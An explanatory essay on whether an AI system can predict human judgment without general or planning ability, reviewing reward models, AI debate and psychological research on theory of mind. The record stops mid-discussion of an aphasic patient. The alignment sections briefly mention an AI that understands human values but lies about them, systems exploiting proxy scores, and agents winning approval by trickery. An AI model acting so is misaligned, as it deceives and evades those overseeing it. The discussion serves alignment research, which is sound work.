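# Can an AI system model human judgment without being generally capable?

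## What the question means and why alignment depends on it

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Human preferences are too detailed to write down as rules, so many alignment methods learn them from examples of human judgments, such as which of two answers someone prefers, whether someone approves of an action, or which side of an argument someone finds convincing. A system trained on such examples acquires some ability to predict people. It is much less clear whether a system can have that ability without being generally capable, and especially without being good at planning and strategy.

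A *human model* is whatever in a system lets it predict what people believe, choose, judge or approve of. Even a shopkeeper's notebook recording that umbrellas sell on wet Mondays is a human model, though a very poor one that contains nothing about what customers believe or want. Psychologists have mostly studied a richer kind, *theory of mind*, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions to others and to predict their behaviour from them.

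The usual test of theory of mind is the *false-belief task*, which asks where someone will look for an object that another person moved without their knowledge. In the best-known version, a doll named Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, a second doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. The child taking the test is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there. Her belief has to be false because otherwise a child could answer correctly by reporting where the marble is, without thinking about what Sally believes. The task also requires abilities other than theory of mind. The child has to follow the story, remember two places and hold back the more obvious answer, and a child who can't do one of these may fail.

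### Predicting a judgment, sharing it and using it

After thirty years in the trade, a wine merchant who never drinks could predict which bottle a regular customer will enjoy without sharing the customer's taste. Whether she then recommends that bottle or talks the customer into a more profitable one depends on what she wants and how good she is at selling.

Discussions of AI often confuse predicting human judgments, caring about them, and reporting them reliably. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about advanced AI, used contraception to illustrate the difference between predicting and caring. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they still use contraceptives untroubled. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 essay on what the institute did and did not expect to be hard, quotes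 that passage and adds that an AI system might understand human values in a way that is no use to anyone else, because it could lie or stay silent when asked about them. Alignment researchers would like a system that takes a description of an outcome and gives roughly the verdict an ordinary person would give. The essay argues that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of that year, was already fairly good at this, but does not claim that GPT-4 cared about the verdicts.

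A system can also share a human judgment in a weaker sense, by reaching it the way people do. According to Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, language models often match human responses for reasons that look nothing like human reasoning. This difference doesn't matter for a predictor as long as its answers match people's, but in unfamiliar cases the different reasoning may lead to different answers.

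### Why alignment methods need the prediction

In the simplest approval-based design, a system estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action after thinking it over at length, and takes the action with the highest estimated rating. That estimate is the system's only source of information about what humans want.

Learning from comparisons works in a similar way. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip they preferred. One network learned to score each moment of a clip so that the scores would predict the choices. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total scores of the two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

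$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Because people make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which lowers the 88% to 84%. A second network did all the acting and learned to get high scores, while the first, a type now called a reward model, only made predictions. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

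Debate, a proposed method for AI safety, relies on predictions of human judgment in two ways. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue over a question that may be too hard for a human judge to answer alone, with the judge picking the winner. First, each debater has to predict what the judge will find convincing. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) points out that if debaters are bad at this, they miss important arguments and the answers get worse. Second, because human judges are slow and expensive, Irving and colleagues suggested having a model trained to predict the judge's decisions judge most debates. They assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, and inferred that this model could be less smart than the debaters. Their suggestion depends on the model predicting the judge well enough despite being much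 less capable than the debaters. Developers can partly check this by showing the same debates to the person and to the model. A debater's own model of the judge is harder to check this way, because it is part of a system trained to win.

Average accuracy will not be enough for any of these uses. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that a system learns from, and gives the example of a car that imitates human drivers. The car's average score can improve because it predicts routine trips more exactly, even while its responses to rare hazards get worse. Predicted approval is also a proxy, and it has to stay accurate in the unusual cases that a system optimizing for high scores will find.

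How much else a predictor of human judgment must know depends on whose judgment it predicts, and under what conditions. Human judgments mix facts with values. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example that people will rate "rain falls from clouds" as a better statement than its denial, so a predictor of ratings needs to have learned something about rain. If the question is whether a particular injury amounts to medical malpractice, predicting a passer-by's snap answer mostly requires familiarity with passers-by. Many alignment researchers would rather have the answer that person would give with all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think, and it is hard to see how a system could predict that without knowing a good deal of medicine and law. So the choice of target can create a need for broad capability, even if modelling people as they are requires little of it.

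### General capability and strategic capability

*General capability* is what a system's scores on many different tasks have in common. Systems that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Statisticians usually estimate the common part as the *first factor* of the scores, the single underlying quantity that accounts for as much of their shared variation as possible. This factor describes a particular collection of systems and tests, so adding different ones can change it, and it need not correspond to a component inside any system.

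*Strategic capability* is the ability to choose and carry out plans that achieve goals, including plans that depend on how others will respond. For example, a firm uses it when it cuts its prices because it expects a rival to match them and go broke. Knowing many facts may help with this, but it is not the same ability.

Much of the worry about advanced AI is about strategic capability. In 2025 Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warned about AI agents that can "autonomously plan, act, and pursue goals" across almost everything people do. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they proposed building a non-agentic system instead, which could also serve as a guardrail on agents. A model of human judgment with no strategic capability is attractive for similar reasons. It could not plan to win approval by trickery, and developers could use its scores to check a system that might. Some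 researchers would go further and keep models of humans out of advanced systems, for fear of manipulation.

### Three senses of "separable"

Two abilities are *separable across systems* if they vary independently from one person, animal or model to another. They are *separable inside a system* if they rely on different parts, so that damaging the parts used for one leaves the other intact. They are *separable by design* if someone can build a system that has one and lacks the other. Two abilities can be separable in one sense but not another, as some invented scores out of 100 show.

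| System | Predicting approval | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 30 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 45 |
| Model 3 | 70 | 60 |
| Model 4 | 80 | 75 |
| Model 4 with region A disabled | 52 | 74 |
| Model 4 with region B disabled | 79 | 31 |

Suppose the first four rows are every model on the market. Prediction and planning improve together across them, because each model had more training than the last and both abilities grow with training. No customer could buy a model that predicts well but plans poorly, so the two abilities are not separable across systems, even though they are cleanly separable inside Model 4.

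The reverse can also happen. Suppose two firms build networks of the same size, and in each network both abilities use the same units. One firm trains mostly on opinion surveys and the other mostly on records of negotiations. The first network is better at predicting approval and the second is better at planning, but damage anywhere in either network lowers both scores.

Separability by design requires only one working example. Someone might train a small network only on survey answers and get a predictor of human judgment that cannot plan, even though no commercial model is like this. With that network added to the table, judgment prediction and general capability would no longer always rise together. Correlations across models therefore need careful interpretation, because they partly reflect what companies have chosen to build. Disabling region B of Model 4 is another way to get such a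 predictor, provided a little further training doesn't restore the ability to plan.

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) reports an across-systems test, though it measures how well models align with the task at hand rather than how well they predict people. Capability explained 43% of the differences between models on a set of professional work tasks and 50% on a set of command-line tasks. A component unrelated to capability explained another 39% on each. The statistical support for that component was good on the command-line tasks and borderline on the professional ones. Even a solid result of this kind would not show whether the two abilities use different parts of any one model.

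### What a dissociation can prove

A *dissociation* is a case in which one ability is present or intact while another is absent or impaired. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* (Chater and Ganis, 1991) gives an everyday example: many people can walk normally but can hardly run, because running demands more of the same legs, lungs and muscles. A single dissociation always leaves open the possibility that both tasks rely on the same resources and the preserved one is simply easier.

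A *double dissociation* is a pair of cases, one showing A without B and the other B without A. People with a broken leg can throw but not run, and people with a broken throwing arm can run but not throw. If both tasks used the same body parts and running were just harder, the second group should not exist.

Research on memory shows how much the second case can add. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes a patient known as HM, who after brain surgery could still repeat a short string of digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Psychologists at the time thought that memories pass through a short-term store on their way to the long-term one, and that HM had lost something needed only for the last stage. A later patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits after a head injury, yet learned new material normally. The earlier explanation ruled this out, so psychologists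 moved towards the view that there is a second route into long-term memory.

A pair of cases rules out damage to a single system only if the scores cross over, with the first patient ahead on one task and the second patient ahead on the other. Suppose instead that one patient scores 95 on the first task and 70 on the second, while another scores 10 and 30. Each does better on a different task, which can look like a double dissociation, but the first patient beats the second on both. Damage to a single system could produce all four scores if performance on the first task holds up under mild damage and then collapses, while performance on the second declines steadily. The two damaged versions of Model 4 in the invented table do cross over, since one scores 79 on prediction and 31 on planning, and the other scores 52 and 74.

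Even a cross-over doesn't show what the parts are. Chater and Ganis took a simple electronic circuit that can either repeat an incoming signal or hold an earlier one, and damaged it in a full range of ways. Five kinds of damage abolished only the repeating, nine only the holding, and sixteen both. The circuit has no separate parts for repeating and holding, though someone who saw only these results would probably infer that it did. Davies accepts that such examples are possible and treats a double dissociation as ordinary scientific evidence, which favours separate parts when they are the best explanation available but isn't proof by itself.

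The difference between one case and two matters a good deal for a human model. Suppose the small network trained only on survey answers predicts approval fairly well but fails every planning test. That is a single dissociation, and planning may merely be the harder test. A developer who is happy with the network as it is might not care why it fails. But if both abilities depend on a shared resource, the extra training needed to make the network an excellent predictor could also teach it to plan. A second system that plans well but predicts people worse than the small network does would be evidence against a shared resource.

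## Children with autism, Down syndrome, Williams syndrome or late access to language

To find people who have good general ability but are poor at predicting others, psychologists have mostly studied children whose development is uneven. In the best-known study, *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985), Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith gave the Sally and Anne task to autistic children, children with Down syndrome and typically developing preschoolers. They also measured the *mental age* of the first two groups, meaning the age at which an average child gets the same test score.

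| Group | Children | Mean age | Verbal mental age | Nonverbal mental age | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 20 | 11 years 11 months | 5 years 5 months | 9 years 3 months | 4 (20%) |
| Down syndrome | 14 | 10 years 11 months | 2 years 11 months | 5 years 11 months | 12 (86%) |
| Typically developing | 27 | 4 years 5 months | not measured | not measured | 23 (85%) |

The experimenter also checked that each child could tell the dolls apart, knew where the marble really was and remembered where Sally had put it. Every child passed these checks, so confusion about the story can't explain the failures. All 16 autistic children who failed pointed to the marble's real location.

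Low general ability couldn't easily explain the failures either, because the autistic children scored well above the children with Down syndrome on both measures of mental age but did far worse on the belief question. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children have a specific deficit in theory of mind, and many psychologists came to treat the result as the standard example of social understanding being separable from intelligence.

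The Down syndrome group is the weak point in the 1985 comparison. Their average verbal mental age was just under three, and most typical three-year-olds fail the task, yet 12 of the 14 children passed. With so few children, that result is compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 57% to 98%. Yirmiya, Solomonica-Levi and colleagues (1996), in *Theory of mind abilities in individuals with autism, Down syndrome*, gave false-belief and deception tasks to autistic people, people with Down syndrome and people whose intellectual disability had no known cause. Typically developing children did better than all three groups, which did not differ from one another. If that is the usual pattern, much of the 1985 contrast disappears.

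### A photograph in place of a belief

The autistic children might still have failed because the task also demands *executive function*, which includes holding back a tempting answer while keeping the relevant facts in mind. The psychologist Deborah Zaitchik designed a task with the same structure but with a Polaroid camera in Sally's place. A child photographs a toy cat on a chair. The experimenter lays the print face down before the child can see it and moves the cat to a bed. Then the child has to say where the cat is in the photograph. The tempting wrong answer is again the object's present location, but the task involves no false belief. Typical children tend to fail both tasks at three and pass both at four.

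In *Does the autistic-child have a metarepresentational deficit* (Leekam and Perner, 1991), autistic children passed the photograph task but failed the belief task. *Domain specificity in conceptual development* (Leslie and Thaiss, 1992) reported the same result, and *Understanding drawings and beliefs* extended it to out-of-date drawings. Leslie had earlier argued that autistic children have trouble with *metarepresentation*, roughly the ability to represent a representation. Leekam and Perner objected that such trouble should affect photographs too, but Leslie took the same finding as evidence that the trouble is confined to mental states.

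The resulting theory, set out in *“Theory of Mind” as a Mechanism of Selective Attention* (Leslie, 2000), is that people have a dedicated *theory of mind mechanism*. When they watch someone act, it produces a description with four parts. If a mother talks into a banana, the parts are the person (mother), the attitude (pretends), the thing it concerns (the banana) and the content ("it is a telephone"). Replacing "pretends" with "believes" gives a description of a false belief. By default, the mechanism treats people's beliefs as true, which is usually correct. Sally's belief is false, so a general process that Leslie calls *selection processing* has to suppress the default and pick the other location. Reasoning about photographs also requires selection processing, but not the theory of mind mechanism.

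On this theory, three-year-olds have a working mechanism but fail because their selection is weak, while autistic children have adequate selection but fail because their mechanism is impaired. Reducing the load on selection should therefore help only the three-year-olds. Surian and Leslie tested this by asking where Sally will look *first*, which draws attention to the original location. Among typical children aged about three years and nine months, the extra word raised the pass rate from 30% to 83%. They weren't simply naming the first hiding place, because 83% of another group correctly chose the new location when Sally had watched the move. In a second experiment, the word again helped typical three-year-olds, though less, and did not help older autistic children.

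### Harder photographs and a train

Leslie's argument depends on the photograph task being as demanding as the belief task, except that it doesn't require reasoning about a belief. Russell, Saltmarsh and Hill (1999), in *What Do Executive Factors Contribute to the Failure on False Belief Tasks*, doubted this. A cat in a picture may be about as noticeable as the real cat on a bed, in which case a child has little temptation to answer with the real cat's location. They made a harder version by photographing an empty screen and then placing a doll in front of it while the picture developed. The correct answer was that the photograph would show nothing, or only the screen.

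Russell and colleagues tested 25 autistic children and 25 children with moderate learning difficulties, matched on verbal mental age. On the ordinary photograph task, 22 in each group passed. On the harder photograph task, 10 autistic children and 18 of the others passed. On the false belief task, 10 autistic children and 23 of the others passed. So autistic children can also do badly on a task that doesn't require reasoning about someone's mind. If a single executive weakness caused both failures, the same children should tend to fail both tasks. However, the autistic children who failed the harder photograph task were not especially likely to fail the false belief task, although a sample of 25 would easily miss a modest link.

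*Understanding the Mind or Predicting Signal-Dependent Action?* (Bowler, Briskman and colleagues, 2005) posed a stronger challenge, using a model railway on which a driverless shuttle carries goods from an airport terminal to a plane. A yellow light sends the shuttle to the yellow landing pad and a blue light sends it to the blue one. Once a child had learned this, the experimenters made the light show the wrong colour and asked where the shuttle would go. Like Sally, the shuttle acts on outdated or mistaken information about where something is, but nobody would ordinarily say that it has a belief.

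Results on the shuttle and Sally tasks were closely correlated among autistic children, children with intellectual disabilities and typically developing children. In the first experiment, verbal mental age alone correctly classified 60% of the 67 children as passing or failing the Sally task. Adding the shuttle result raised this to 85%. A second experiment, in which a toy bird set off the wrong light, gave much the same result. Bowler and colleagues recruited children to get a mix of passes and failures, so little can be inferred from the pass rates about how common failure is. Nor can we tell from the correlations which ability depends on the other. A child might also pass the shuttle task by treating the shuttle as if it had beliefs.

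Still, the result suggests an explanation for the photograph findings that doesn't require a mechanism used only for reasoning about minds. Sally and the shuttle both act on false information, whereas a photograph doesn't act at all. Autistic children may have difficulty predicting actions based on false information, whoever or whatever is acting. That difficulty would be narrower than low general intelligence but broader than a problem with theory of mind.

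### Autistic people who pass

A fifth of the autistic children in the 1985 study passed. *The autistic child's theory of mind*, a follow-up on this subgroup, described autism as a possible case of delay and reported that the children were severely impaired on harder questions about what one person thinks another person thinks. Language ability accounted for many of the passes. Francesca Happé pooled results from 70 autistic people in 1995 and estimated that they had an even chance of passing at a verbal mental age of nine years and two months, compared with four years for typically developing children.

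Happé's finding is hard to reconcile with a simple missing-mechanism theory, under which the impairment should not go away as vocabulary grows. One reply is that autistic people work out the answer in another way. *Training Syntax to Enhance Theory of Mind in Children with ASD* describes the idea that people can infer mental states by direct perception or by reasoning, and that autistic people rely mainly on reasoning supported by language. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019) doubt this in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*. They question why autistic people would be the ones to solve the problem with language, when autism by definition involves difficulty with communication. They prefer the simpler explanation that the tasks require a lot of language and people with less of it do worse. In one study they cite, vocabulary predicted nearly three quarters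 of the variation in false-belief scores.

If only correct predictions are needed, it doesn't matter how a person reaches them in a story about a marble, but it may matter in a conversation, where there is less time to reason.

Gernsbacher and Yergeau also list several studies that found no significant difference between autistic and other children on simple false-belief tasks. But *The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* states that a large number of studies have replicated the 1985 finding. Both can be true if the result depends on the verbal ability of the children recruited, as Happé's estimate suggests. In a second early experiment, in 1986, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith had children arrange pictures into stories. Autistic children did about 1.7 standard deviations worse than others on stories that depended on a character's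 mistaken expectation. When four other teams repeated the experiment, the average difference was 0.04.

The most damaging objection on the question of separability is that tests of theory of mind barely correlate with one another. One popular test asks people to explain why story characters say things they don't literally mean, and another asks them to choose a word for the mental state shown by a photographed pair of eyes. Gernsbacher and Yergeau report an average correlation of 0.09 between the two across 27 samples. If both tests measured the same ability, even badly, the correlation should be higher. So when someone fails one of them, it isn't obvious what they lack.

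Damian Milton, an autistic researcher, raised a different problem in 2012, which he called *double empathy*. He argued that people with very different experiences and ways of communicating misunderstand each other, and that psychologists have wrongly attributed the whole misunderstanding to the autistic person. Non-autistic people also struggle to understand autistic people, but the usual tests measure only how well autistic people predict others. This is a good reason to ask *whom* a person or system can predict before calling them good at modelling people. Milton's argument explains poor results on tests of emotional expression or conversational hints better than poor results on the Sally task, since autistic and non-autistic people presumably both look for a marble where they left it.

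### Williams syndrome as the reverse case

Williams syndrome is a rare genetic condition that usually causes mild or moderate intellectual disability and severe difficulty with spatial tasks such as copying a pattern of blocks. People with the condition are often talkative, unusually sociable and very interested in faces, so it looked like the opposite of autism. If they also understood other minds well, the condition would be an example of social understanding without much general ability.

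In "Is There a Social Module?" (1995), Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues reported that most of their participants with Williams syndrome passed false-belief tasks despite low scores on general intelligence tests. They took this as evidence that the ability to understand other people's beliefs can be spared when general intelligence is impaired. But the participants ranged from older children to young adults, and typical children pass these tasks at four. Someone with a substantial intellectual disability can reach the level of a four-year-old by fifteen, so passing didn't show that the ability was spared.

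Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan (2000) made a fairer comparison by testing younger children with Williams syndrome against children of similar age, IQ and language ability who had either Prader-Willi syndrome (another genetic condition) or a nonspecific intellectual disability. The children with Williams syndrome did no better than the others on false-belief tasks. Gernsbacher and Yergeau also list Williams syndrome among many conditions in which people tend to fail these tasks.

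In earlier research, adults with Williams syndrome had been better than adults with Prader-Willi syndrome at judging mental states from photographs of eyes. Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan proposed that theory of mind has a *social-perceptual* component, which reads feelings and intentions from faces, voices and movements, and a *social-cognitive* component, which reasons about what people believe. On their account, the perceptual component is relatively spared in Williams syndrome, while belief reasoning is about as weak as expected from general ability.

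This helps explain why different tests of theory of mind agree so poorly. It also rules out the best candidate for a reverse case, at least for beliefs. A person may notice at once that a friend is upset but have no idea what the friend wrongly thinks happened.

### Deaf children and Nicaraguan signers

More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, and most of those parents don't know a sign language when the child is born. A deaf child of deaf parents can learn to sign from birth, but a deaf child of hearing parents may have little access to any language for years. Comparing these two groups lets psychologists study late access to language in children who have no intellectual disability.

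Brenda Schick and colleagues published the largest such comparison in 2007, with 176 deaf children. Those with deaf, signing parents did as well on false-belief tasks as hearing children of the same age. Those with hearing parents were behind, even on tasks that used pictures and needed few words. Passing was predicted by both vocabulary and understanding of sentences like "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket", which can be true even if the marble is somewhere else. Weak executive function doesn't seem to explain the delay. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning over time* reports that deaf children educated in spoken language matched hearing children on executive tasks but were significantly delayed on false belief.

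An even clearer case comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children brought together in new schools from the late 1970s began to create a sign language. The first group had only a rudimentary form of it, and younger children who came later learned a richer one. Pyers and Senghas (2009) tested both groups as adolescents or adults, using a false-belief task that involved very little language. Signers from the first group used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and they generally failed the task, even though they were adults with decades of experience with other people. The younger signers did much better.

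Pyers and Senghas tested them again about two years later. Some of the older signers had picked up more mental-state signs from contact with younger ones, and their understanding of false belief had also improved. Each group had only a handful of people, and the study can't show that particular signs caused the improvement, since contact with younger signers brings much else besides new vocabulary. It does show that adults can go without reliable belief reasoning for decades and then acquire it. Ordinary social experience and an adult's general ability were apparently not enough to produce it.

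### How much belief reasoning shares with other abilities

Unusual cases can make two abilities look more independent than they are in most people. Milligan, Astington and Dack (2007) combined 104 studies of young children and found an average correlation of 0.43 between language and false-belief scores. Devine and Hughes (2014), in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, combined 102 studies covering 9,994 children aged three to six and found a correlation of 0.38 between false-belief scores and executive function. Squaring these correlations shows that false-belief scores share about 18% of their variation with language and 14% with executive function. The true shares are probably larger, because a test with one or two pass-or-fail questions is noisy, and noise lowers correlations.

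Neither result shows by itself that one ability helps to produce another. Devine and Hughes did find that early executive function predicted later false-belief understanding, but not the reverse. Language may account for part of that link. *The roles of language and executive function in Mandarin-speaking children's theory of mind development* (Li and Leung, 2024) tested 160 children and found that language still predicted false-belief scores after controlling for age and executive function.

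Some studies make theory of mind look almost completely independent of intelligence. In *Can only intelligent children do mind reading* (2008), Rajkumar, Yovan and colleagues had 95 Indian children aged 8 to 11 arrange pictures into stories. Some of the stories depended on a false belief, and the rest on physical events or familiar routines. Each child's score on the false-belief stories minus their score on the other stories had almost no correlation with IQ, and the researchers concluded that theory of mind is a distinct ability.

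But before the subtraction, the false-belief score had a correlation of 0.70 with IQ. The general score had one of 0.77. Given the spread of the scores (standard deviations of 1.49, 1.59 and, for the difference, 1.29), the near-zero result follows by arithmetic:

$$\frac{0.70 \times 1.49 - 0.77 \times 1.59}{1.29} \approx -0.14$$

The subtraction removes the effect of whatever helps with all picture stories, including intelligence. That is reasonable for testing whether anything specific to beliefs remains. But it is the wrong measure of how well a child of low general ability will predict people, because the child has to use all of these abilities together to make the prediction. On that question, the study suggests that predicting people depends on general ability.

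Some people of ordinary general ability reason poorly about beliefs, most clearly the deaf people who learned language late. There is much less evidence of people who reason about beliefs well despite low general ability, which is the combination that matters for building an AI system that models human judgment but can do little else. The two main candidates were the children with Down syndrome studied in 1985 and people with Williams syndrome, and later comparisons supported neither. All of these cases are also weak evidence about whether the mind has a separate part for reasoning about beliefs, because a difficulty present from early childhood affects everything learned afterwards. Brain damage in adults is a more direct test.

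Perhaps the best example of belief reasoning without much general or strategic capability is an ordinary four-year-old, who can predict where Sally will look but could not plan a dinner. But this ability is fragile. Leslie and Polizzi told four-year-olds about a girl who wants to put a fish in one of two boxes, but not in the one with a sick kitten, which might eat the fish and get worse. When the girl knew where the kitten was, 15 of 16 children predicted her choice. When she was wrong about it, only 38% did. All the children who got it wrong had correctly said a moment earlier where she thought the kitten was. They knew what she believed and what she wanted, but couldn't combine the two to predict her choice.

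## Adults: test scores and brain damage

Most adults find the Sally and Anne task trivial, so psychologists use harder tests to compare adults. In the most widely used, the *Eyes test*, people look at 36 photographs of pairs of eyes and choose which of four words, such as "scared" or "contemplative", best fits each pair. In other tests, people answer questions about what the characters in short stories think or feel. If scores on these tests were unrelated to general ability, that would suggest that humans, at least, can be good at judging what others think and feel without being good at much else.

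### One set of scores, two interpretations

Coyle, Elpers and colleagues (2018), in *General Intelligence (g), ACT Scores, and Theory of Mind*, compared college students' scores on the Eyes test and a short-story test with their scores on the ACT, a US college-entrance exam. They extracted a general factor (*g*) from the ACT subtests and a theory of mind factor from the two social tests. *g* predicted the theory of mind factor with a coefficient of 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Students' particular strengths, such as doing better at mathematics than their *g* would suggest, had almost no relationship with the social scores. Coyle and colleagues concluded that the link between intelligence and theory of mind came from "not much more than *g*".

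In *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence*, Navarro, Goring and Conway (2021) analysed an enlarged version of the same data. It included 278 students with scores on both social tests and on ACT mathematics, English and reading. Repeating the earlier analysis gave a coefficient of 0.57, similar to the earlier result but slightly lower. However, the three ACT scores together explained only about 11% of the variation in the social scores.

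The two figures are compatible. The 0.57 describes the theory of mind factor, which contains only what the two social tests have in common. Squaring it shows that the general factor accounts for about 32% of the variation in that common part. Because the common part is only about 35% of the variation in either test, the general factor accounts for about 11% of each test's variation (32% of 35%).

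Navarro and colleagues disagreed with Coyle and colleagues mainly about what a general factor is. In a *reflective* model, the factor causes the scores, as the weather causes similar readings on nearby thermometers. In a *formative* model, the factor only summarizes the scores, as a price index summarizes the prices of bread, rent and petrol without causing them. Navarro and colleagues prefer the formative model, in which scores correlate because different tasks use overlapping mental processes, with no single ability behind them all.

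With a formative factor, the coefficient was 0.56, so we can't tell from the data which kind of model is right. In the formative model, English contributed more than any other ACT subtest and mathematics contributed almost nothing. Navarro and colleagues inferred that the link with theory of mind depended mainly on language.

If a single general ability drives performance on social tests, a system that lacks it should do badly on them. If the general factor is only a summary of the scores, a system could predict people well with just the particular processes that social tasks use, even if it were very bad at algebra. Researchers face the same choice between these two interpretations when they extract a general factor from AI benchmark scores.

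The correlations in the students' data make the role of mathematics easier to see.

| | Mathematics | English | Reading | Eyes test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.68 | | | |
| Reading | 0.56 | 0.74 | | |
| Eyes test | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.28 | |
| Short stories | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

Students who were good at mathematics did somewhat better on the social tests. If this were only because they also tended to be good at English, the expected correlation between mathematics and the Eyes test would be 0.68 × 0.30, or 0.20, which matches the table. For the stories, the expected correlation is 0.22 and the actual one is 0.24.

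This doesn't refute Coyle and colleagues, because the correlations among the three ACT subtests imply that English alone correlates at about 0.95 with their common factor. The numbers would therefore be almost the same whether that factor is called "general intelligence" or "skill with English". Telling them apart would require more non-verbal tests. *Eyes and IQ* (Baker and colleagues, 2014) provides some evidence of this kind. It pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between the Eyes test and intelligence. Verbal and non-verbal intelligence contributed about equally, which counts against a purely linguistic explanation.

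### Noisy tests that barely agree

The two social tests correlate with each other at only 0.35, hardly more than the 0.33 between the stories and an English exam.

Part of the reason is noise. A test's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people, as opposed to lucky guesses, lapses of attention and the like. Low reliability shrinks correlations in a predictable way:

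$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

Tsui, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of Theory of Mind Tasks in Schizophrenia, ASD, and Nonclinical Populations*, combined results from 90 studies. In adults without a psychiatric diagnosis, the average reliability was 0.65 for the Eyes test and 0.66 for a test based on a short story. If the students' tests were about this reliable, even two tests of exactly the same ability would have an observed correlation of only 0.65. The true correlation behind the observed 0.35 would be

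$$\frac{0.35}{\sqrt{0.65 \times 0.66}} \approx 0.53$$

Entrance exams are much more reliable. If the English test has a reliability of 0.90, the same correction raises its correlation with the stories from 0.33 to 0.43. Noise therefore makes the social tests look less related than they are, but even with a true correlation of 0.53, they would still measure largely different things.

Other comparisons show weaker agreement. Gernsbacher and Yergeau reported an average correlation of 0.09 between the Eyes test and another story test, which rises to only about 0.14 after a similar correction. Yeung, Apperly and Devine (2024), in *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind*, reviewed 273 studies that used 75 tests. They counted a correlation of 0.19 or more as evidence that two tests agree, which is a lenient standard. Among the eight most popular tests, 18 of 27 correlations met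 that standard, and correcting for unreliability added only three more.

Many of these tests are also too easy. Yeung and colleagues found that, of the tests with enough data to judge, about half had an average score above 85% of the maximum on at least one part, which leaves little room for good performers to stand out. Researchers designed most of the 75 tests to detect differences between groups, such as patients and healthy people, and only about a third to detect differences among individuals.

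Social tests disagree with one another from early childhood, though better tests might agree more. In *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood* (2019), Warnell and Redcay gave a range of tests to preschoolers, older children and adults. Performance varied widely, but at every age a person's score on one test barely predicted their score on another. In *What is theory of mind?* (2022), Navarro used several statistical methods to compare social tests with intelligence tests. She concluded that the social tests measure something beyond general cognitive ability, but not a single ability.

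The Eyes test may not even measure how well people read eyes. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a version in which people answered in their own words instead of choosing from four options. Only about 40% of their answers matched the official answer even on whether the mental state was positive or negative. The list of options, and knowing words like "contemplative", may give people a good deal of help on the usual version. In *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults*, Eyes scores correlated 0.42 with understanding stories about mental states and 0.35 with understanding stories about physical events. The sample included both children and adults, and older participants do better on most tests, so age probably inflated both correlations.

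Theory of mind depends on intelligence more in some tests than in others, and nobody has shown that the popular tests measure a general skill at predicting people. Yeung and colleagues looked for research on whether people who score higher on the eight most popular tests do better in real social life. They found nine relevant results, and only four were positive.

### Brain regions for thinking about thoughts

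If belief reasoning has its own machinery, some parts of the brain should be active mainly when people think about minds. In 2003 Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher had adults in a brain scanner read stories about false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs, much like the pair of tasks that Leslie and others had given to autistic children. The *temporoparietal junction*, an area on each side of the brain where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, was more active during the belief stories. It responded much less to descriptions of what people looked like, so it wasn't just reacting to the mention of a person.

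It is part of what neuroscientists call the *theory-of-mind network*, which also includes parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, and a few other areas. Different social tests engage different parts of the network, which is consistent with how poorly the tests agree with one another.

A scanner can show that an area is active during a task, but not that the task depends on it or that the area does nothing else. The right temporoparietal junction also becomes active when something unexpected draws a person's attention, and neuroscientists disagree about whether the same tissue does both jobs.

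Brain damage gives more direct evidence of what a task depends on. In 2004 Samson, Apperly and colleagues described three patients with damage around the left temporoparietal junction who failed false-belief tasks even when the tasks made few other demands. This looked like the loss of a specialised ability, but when Apperly's group later gave brain-injured patients a closely matched photograph task, their results on the two tasks were consistent. The damaged area may be necessary for reasoning about any outdated representation, whether it is a belief or a photograph. Bowler and colleagues' task with a driverless shuttle raised a similar doubt about whether the belief tasks used with autistic children measure an ability specific to beliefs.

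### Belief reasoning without grammar

In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported a clearer separation in a man with *aphasia*, a loss of language caused by brain damage. The man, known as SA, had extensive damage to the left side of his brain. He could understand many individual words but could not produce sentences, or reliably understand ones in which word order determines who did what to whom. After Varley and Siegal used simple cues to teach him what the test questions meant, he passed tests of false belief. He also did well on tests of causal reasoning. Researchers have since reported similar results in other patients, including one who could work out what one person believed about another person's belief.

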